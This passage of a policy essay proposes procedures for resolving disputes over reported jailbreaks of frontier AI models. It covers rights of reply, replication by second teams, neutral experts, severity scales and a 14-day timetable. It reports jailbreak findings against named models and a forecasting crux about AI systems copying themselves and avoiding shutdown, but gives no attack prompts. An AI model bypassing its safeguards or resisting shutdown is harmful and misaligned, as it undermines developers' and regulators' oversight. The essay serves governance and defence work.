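The simplest procedure is to give the developer the evidence against it and read its reply before making a final decision. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, routinely sends a draft report to the agency it has audited, usually allows seven to 30 days for comments, and prints the agency's reply with the report. The agency can correct factual mistakes, and readers can see what it still disputes.

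Officials may object that their evidence is secret. An American appeals court considered this problem in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that the government could withhold classified evidence but should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond, even though national security was at stake. The ruling protected property that Ralls already owned, so it might not help a developer that needs a licence to sell abroad, but it shows that a company can be given a chance to respond even when some of the evidence is secret.

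Anthropic could have replied more usefully in June if it had known what it was replying to. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, mentions reports of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies. If officials had several findings, Amodei may have spent the afternoon answering only one of them. A two-page statement of grounds would have told him what the findings were.

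The right of reply tests only the evidence that officials disclose, and it can cause long delays. Critics blamed a similar practice for part of the delay in Britain's Iraq war inquiry, which began in 2009 and reported in 2016. A deadline and a page limit for replies would prevent most of this delay.

### Asking a second team to repeat the test

If experts disagree about how a model responded to certain prompts, another team can try those prompts again. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for this. They would take in new jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, and test them on other companies' models.

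Reproducing another team's jailbreak can be quick. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute took a few hours to find a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in a single exchange, and a few days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. (CNAS doesn't describe the Fable 5 jailbreak as universal.) A team that receives a finished technique should need less time than one that has to invent it.

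The second team has to make enough attempts to tell the rival estimates apart. Suppose the developer says its new safeguard lets a technique through 1% of the time, and the people who found the technique say 5%. In 300 independent attempts, the second team should see about three successes if the developer is right and about 15 if the finders are. If the team sides with the finders when it sees eight or more successes, and with the developer otherwise, it has less than a 2% chance of being wrong in either case. Fifty attempts would be too few, because the team would then expect only 0.5 or 2.5 successes.

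A second team that repeats a test exactly will also repeat any mistake in the method, such as testing only easy targets, so it should vary the test afterwards.

The second team also needs permission to share what it learns. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes outsiders use to report security flaws. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 is unusually open. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay, and doesn't cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

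### Appointing a neutral expert

Officials who don't want to rely on either side's expert can appoint their own. American federal judges have this power but seldom use it. In 1993 Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found that only about a fifth of the judges they surveyed had ever appointed an expert. When judges did appoint one, the outcome almost always matched the expert's advice. An appointed expert can therefore effectively make the decision, and a poor choice of expert may be hard to correct.

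In the best-known American example, Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists in 1996 to assess whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. About two years later they reported that the evidence didn't support a link. Claimants complained that one of the four had financial dealings with a manufacturer while serving on the panel, but Pointer let the report stand.

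An expert could check one jailbreak in days, because the work doesn't require reading decades of medical research. Choosing the expert could take longer, since someone has to look for conflicts of interest and arrange access. An agency would need a list of experts it had already vetted, like the European Commission's scientific panel. Because a neutral expert can be as wrong as a partisan one, the agency should also let both sides comment on the expert's draft.

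### Questioning the experts together

In Australian courts and tribunals, opposing experts often meet before the hearing, usually without lawyers, and write a joint statement listing what they agree on, what they dispute and their reasons. At the hearing they sit together, answer the same questions, and can comment on each other's answers or question each other directly. Lawyers call this concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing".

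The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Australian government decisions until another body replaced it in 2024, tried the method in its New South Wales office and published an evaluation in 2005. Tribunal members mostly found it easier to compare the experts' evidence and thought the method improved their decisions. The effect on hearing length was less clear.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The tribunal chose cases that seemed suitable and relied largely on questionnaires, so the study shows that people liked the method but not that decisions became more accurate. The tribunal also had no independent way to check which decisions were right. An AI agency could sometimes check its findings against later tests. If it asked experts for a joint statement in a randomly chosen half of its disputes, it could compare how often its findings held up with and without one.

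For AI disputes, the joint statement would probably be more useful than the hearing. Two evaluators might discover in ten minutes that one had tested a model with its classifiers on and the other with them off. They could write most joint statements in a day. But a confident or senior expert may pressure a colleague into conceding too much, and two experts who share a mistaken assumption will list it as agreed. Officials should let each expert add a private note and ask how the experts reached any important agreement.

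### Why nobody set up the science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal procedure, an "institution for scientific judgment", which soon became known as the science court. A presidential task force he led worked out the details in 1976. Each side would list the factual statements it considered most important, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. A mediator would try to narrow the differences. The two sides would then argue about the statements still in dispute, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the matter. The panel would publish its view of the facts but make no recommendation, because Kantrowitz thought elected officials should decide questions of value.

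Several hundred people discussed the plan at a conference in Virginia that year, but the government never set up the court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, since someone has to choose which facts the court would examine. They also feared that the public would treat the verdict as final, and that a contest would push scientists into more extreme positions.

Minnesota came closest to holding a science court. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered one to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line, with its health effects as the main subject. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line and had treated them fairly. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never sat.

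A science court would have had a similar problem with the June dispute. It could have ruled on whether other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, but officials who thought any bypass of a Mythos-class model was unacceptable would have called the question irrelevant. Kantrowitz's first step is still worth copying. If both sides had exchanged ten factual statements on 12 June and marked each one "accept" or "challenge", officials could have seen by evening that hardly anyone disputed whether the prompts worked.

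### Advisory committees and the aducanumab vote

The FDA uses a looser procedure. For some difficult drugs, it asks a committee of outside specialists to read briefing papers, hear from the company, FDA staff and the public, and vote on set questions. The vote isn't binding, and in a study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues, the agency departed from it 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee.

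A 2023 study by C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues gives a different impression. For 2010 to 2021, it found that the FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. Part of the difference may come from timing. Daval's team followed decisions until late 2022, so a drug that the FDA first refused and later approved could count as agreement with a favourable vote. Neither study can show who was right when the agency and its committee disagreed.

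The most notorious disagreement was over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. It later reported that one showed a benefit at a high dose, while the other didn't. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

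The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, reasoning that it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. The agency hadn't asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the committee.

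An agency may have good reasons to overrule its advisers, but here it changed the question after the vote. An AI agency could do the same by asking a panel whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything new, then basing its decision on the developer's attitude. To prevent this, the agency should have to return to the panel before relying on a new technical ground.

Federal advisory committees normally have to announce a meeting at least 15 days ahead, and preparing for the meeting usually takes much longer. A standing panel that met by video and kept its papers confidential could vote within a few days, though the public would learn about the meeting only afterwards.

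### Protecting staff who disagree

An agency's own staff may be the people best able to spot a weakness in its technical argument. An FDA statistician had argued that the evidence for aducanumab was inadequate, and the advisory committee could read his review. A written dissent like this gives outsiders a technical argument to examine, which a vote alone doesn't.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal channel for such objections. An employee submits a "differing professional opinion", and a panel of colleagues who weren't involved in the decision reviews it. The employee can suggest people for the panel. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

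In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this channel to call for the plant to shut down. He argued that, because of new information about nearby earthquake faults, it should stay shut until its owner had shown it was safe. The panel disagreed, and the commission's top manager rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed his dissent. Peck got written answers to his argument, and the rejection doesn't show that the channel failed, because he may have been wrong. But the commission's staff surveys have found that some employees fear for their careers if they dissent, despite rules against retaliation.

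An AI agency couldn't wait a year, but a tester can write a one-page dissent in an hour. If someone at CAISI thought on 12 June that the bypass was trivial, or worse than Anthropic admitted, they could have written that page and Lutnick could have read it before he signed the letter. The rule would need to require that the page go directly to the person who decides, since a manager who disagrees with it has a reason to leave it out.

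### What happened when rivals argued for two months

All these procedures assume that experts will learn something from confronting each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on a much larger question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024). In April and May 2023, it had 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk work with 11 who were concerned about it. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The concerned participants were all specialists in AI or related risks.

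In this adversarial collaboration, people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would settle it. They read background material, discussed it and made forecasts. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

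They also looked for "cruxes", events that would change people's minds. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely the event was and how much their forecast would change if it did or didn't happen. One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, evaluators such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even resolving that question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

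The organisers found some evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed only because they misunderstood each other or hadn't tried hard enough. Similarly, according to a press account quoted by Ethical Psychology, if participants had lacked information or never met the opposing arguments, they should have changed their views more during the project. Different expectations for the years before 2030 didn't explain much of the gap either. The groups differed more about the longer term and about how to reason. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and wanted strong evidence for an extraordinary claim. The concerned group thought machines more intelligent than people would make past rates of change a poor guide.

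The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on a broader question, which was how likely AI is to cause severe harm over the next thousand years. The sceptics said 30% and the concerned group said 40%. Severe harm included a large fall in population or very low well-being, as well as extinction. Part of the original dispute was therefore about timing and which outcomes to count.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often other experts would converge. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), describes it as exploring the limits of the method. But a jailbreak dispute is easier in one important respect, because a team can find out in days whether a bypass works on a harder target, while no test run this week can show what AI will do by 2100. If officials with strong prior fears about Mythos-class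 models had first said which result, if any, would reassure them, they could have learned whether the test was worth running.

### The jailbreak severity scale

Even if everyone accepts the test results, they still need a way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early draft of a scale after the June dispute, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had received feedback from the government. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

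Raters score the four criteria that Anthropic outlined on 30 June: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth across targets and tasks, ease of turning the jailbreak into an attack, and discoverability. They add up the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

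If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it gets CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, raters can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the model has found a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

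As of 9 November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, had just released version 1.0 of a similar framework, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Raters grade each factor from 0 to 3 and arrive at a rating from low to critical (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The forum doesn't want people to rely on the framework yet and is taking comments until 21 December. No government appears to have adopted either version.

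CNAS had proposed its own criteria on 26 June, for officials to use:

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely it works | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easily someone can use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate criterion |
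| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long tasks | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | Depth |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | No fixed levels |
| Who decides a disputed rating | Not specified | Not specified | A process run by CAISI and the NSA |

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's plan with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Experience with that system suggests that a shared scale isn't enough to make raters agree. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 of its users and found that they rated some common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% changed their severity ratings. Rating jailbreaks requires at least as many judgement calls, so an agency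 should ask several people to score each case separately before they discuss it.

### Are developers writing their own standard?

The obvious objection is that the companies writing the scale will be judged by it. Critics can point to an example in Anthropic's draft. If raters considered only the results in Amazon's report, they would rate the finding CJS-0 because Anthropic replicated those results on weaker models, however broad or easy to use the technique was.

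That doesn't make the criterion wrong. Anyone who wants to prevent harm should care whether an attacker could do the same with another tool, and CNAS also gives a low rating to abilities that are already available. Amazon, which reported the bypass, is also helping to write the scale. Raters can raise a level but not lower it, which makes the scale stricter than it might have been.

The bigger problem is the baseline raters use to judge how much a jailbreak adds to the danger. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that when the research group FAR.AI tested four models in July, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. If raters count what an attacker can already get from a badly protected rival, the developer with the weakest safeguards lowers the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks. Each new jailbreak could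 then score close to zero while the total danger keeps growing. Raters could avoid this by also recording how dangerous the ability is, regardless of whether other models provide it.

The draft also leaves the most important June question open to two readings. Raters have to decide whether to score what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 or what a skilled attacker could get with the same technique. The score might be zero for the first and high for the second.

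*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies take over from developers in setting hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The government already does this for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. These bodies would publish the AI levels within six months, and independent examiners would check that companies comply. Levels set this way would be more legitimate, but the agencies would still need the developers' test data and jailbreak reports to write sensible ones, and a scale that took six months to write could need revising soon afterwards.

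As a compromise, the government could borrow the developers' criteria but choose the baseline, the level at which it will act and the people who settle disputed ratings. It could first ask outsiders to score old jailbreaks without telling them which company's model each one targeted. If developers consistently gave their own cases lower scores than the outsiders did, everyone would know how much to trust their ratings.

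### An illustration: 14 days for a disputed safeguard

The following hypothetical timetable combines the quicker parts of the procedures above for a case in which an outside company reports a jailbreak and the developer says it is minor. Officials could still order an interim measure on day 0, which would expire on day 14.

| Day | Who acts | What they submit or do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agency | Records the report and tells the developer |
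| 1 | Finder | All prompts, outputs and failed attempts, the version tested and the names of the testers |
| 1 | Developer | A preserved copy of the model and its safeguards as they were |
| 1 | Agency | A two-page statement of its grounds |
| 2 | Agency | Names a neutral chair and a second team from a vetted list, and hears objections that day |
| 3 | Finder and developer | Lists of factual statements, definitions and predictions for each test; the chair then fixes the test plan |
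| 4–8 | Second team | Repeats the finding exactly, then tries variations, harder targets and weaker models |
| 9 | Second team | Sends its results and logs to the chair and both sides' named experts |
| 10 | Finder and developer | Replies of up to ten pages, including any narrower restriction the developer can apply |
| 11 | Experts for both sides and the second team | A joint statement of what they agree on and dispute |
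| 12 | Officials and chair | Question the experts together, and the original testers by phone |
| 13 | Chair and agency staff | The chair's findings and a severity rating, with any staff dissent attached |
| 14 | Deciding official | A decision with written reasons, and a public summary |

The agency would keep the prompts and any exploit code on its own computers. Each side would name two experts who could read them there but not take copies. The second team would test on software with planted flaws, so a leak wouldn't expose a real company. If officials relied on secret intelligence, they would tell the developer the gist, and a chair with a security clearance would read the rest. A developer can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen, so the written reasons should include whether the decision would have been the same without it.

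If the procedure had started on 12 June, day 14 would have been 26 June, when Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Anthropic says it spent about two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, so the procedure needn't have taken longer than the negotiations did.

By the end of day 1, Anthropic would have known whether officials were relying on Amazon's report, other companies' findings, suspected Chinese access or all three. Officials would have known how many attempts had failed. By day 8 they would have had an independent check of Anthropic's claim about weaker models, and some evidence on whether the bypass worked on harder targets. Success on those targets would have been strong evidence of danger, while five days of failure would have been reassuring but not conclusive. On day 11 the experts could have examined the disputed script together and described what it did, without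 having to agree on what to call it.

The procedure couldn't have settled how much risk the government should accept from a Mythos-class model, or whether Anthropic had taken the report seriously enough. Officials would still have had to decide those questions and explain their answers.

### Cost and delay

Suppose the second team's four people and the two sides' four experts each work for five days, and the chair and three agency staff each work for ten. That comes to 80 person-days, which at $2,000 a day would cost $160,000, plus computing. CAISI could afford this once or twice, but ten cases a year would cost $1.6m, more than a tenth of even the higher estimate of its budget. The agency could charge developers a yearly fee to cover the cost, but not a fee for each case, because that would encourage rivals to file complaints.

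The procedure would also need to screen out minor reports, since most jailbreaks need only a private message to the developer. Briefly rerunning the reported prompts on day 0 would remove those that don't work at all, and a rough severity rating could rank the rest.

The parties would have different reasons to stall. A developer whose model is still on sale gains from every extra day. If it doesn't hand over the preserved version, officials should be allowed to assume the worst about any question that testing that version could have settled. A finder that won't supply its failed attempts should likewise lose the benefit of the doubt, particularly if it competes with the developer. Officials who have already suspended the model may be in no hurry either, but an order that expires on day 14 gives them a reason to finish.

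A developer could also release a new safeguard on day 7 and declare the dispute over. The second team should test the new safeguard and finish testing the old one, because the result will help officials judge the next report about the same developer. Rivals may learn to time their reports for a competitor's launch day. The agency can't refuse a true report because of its timing, but it can publish how many of each company's earlier reports the second team could reproduce.
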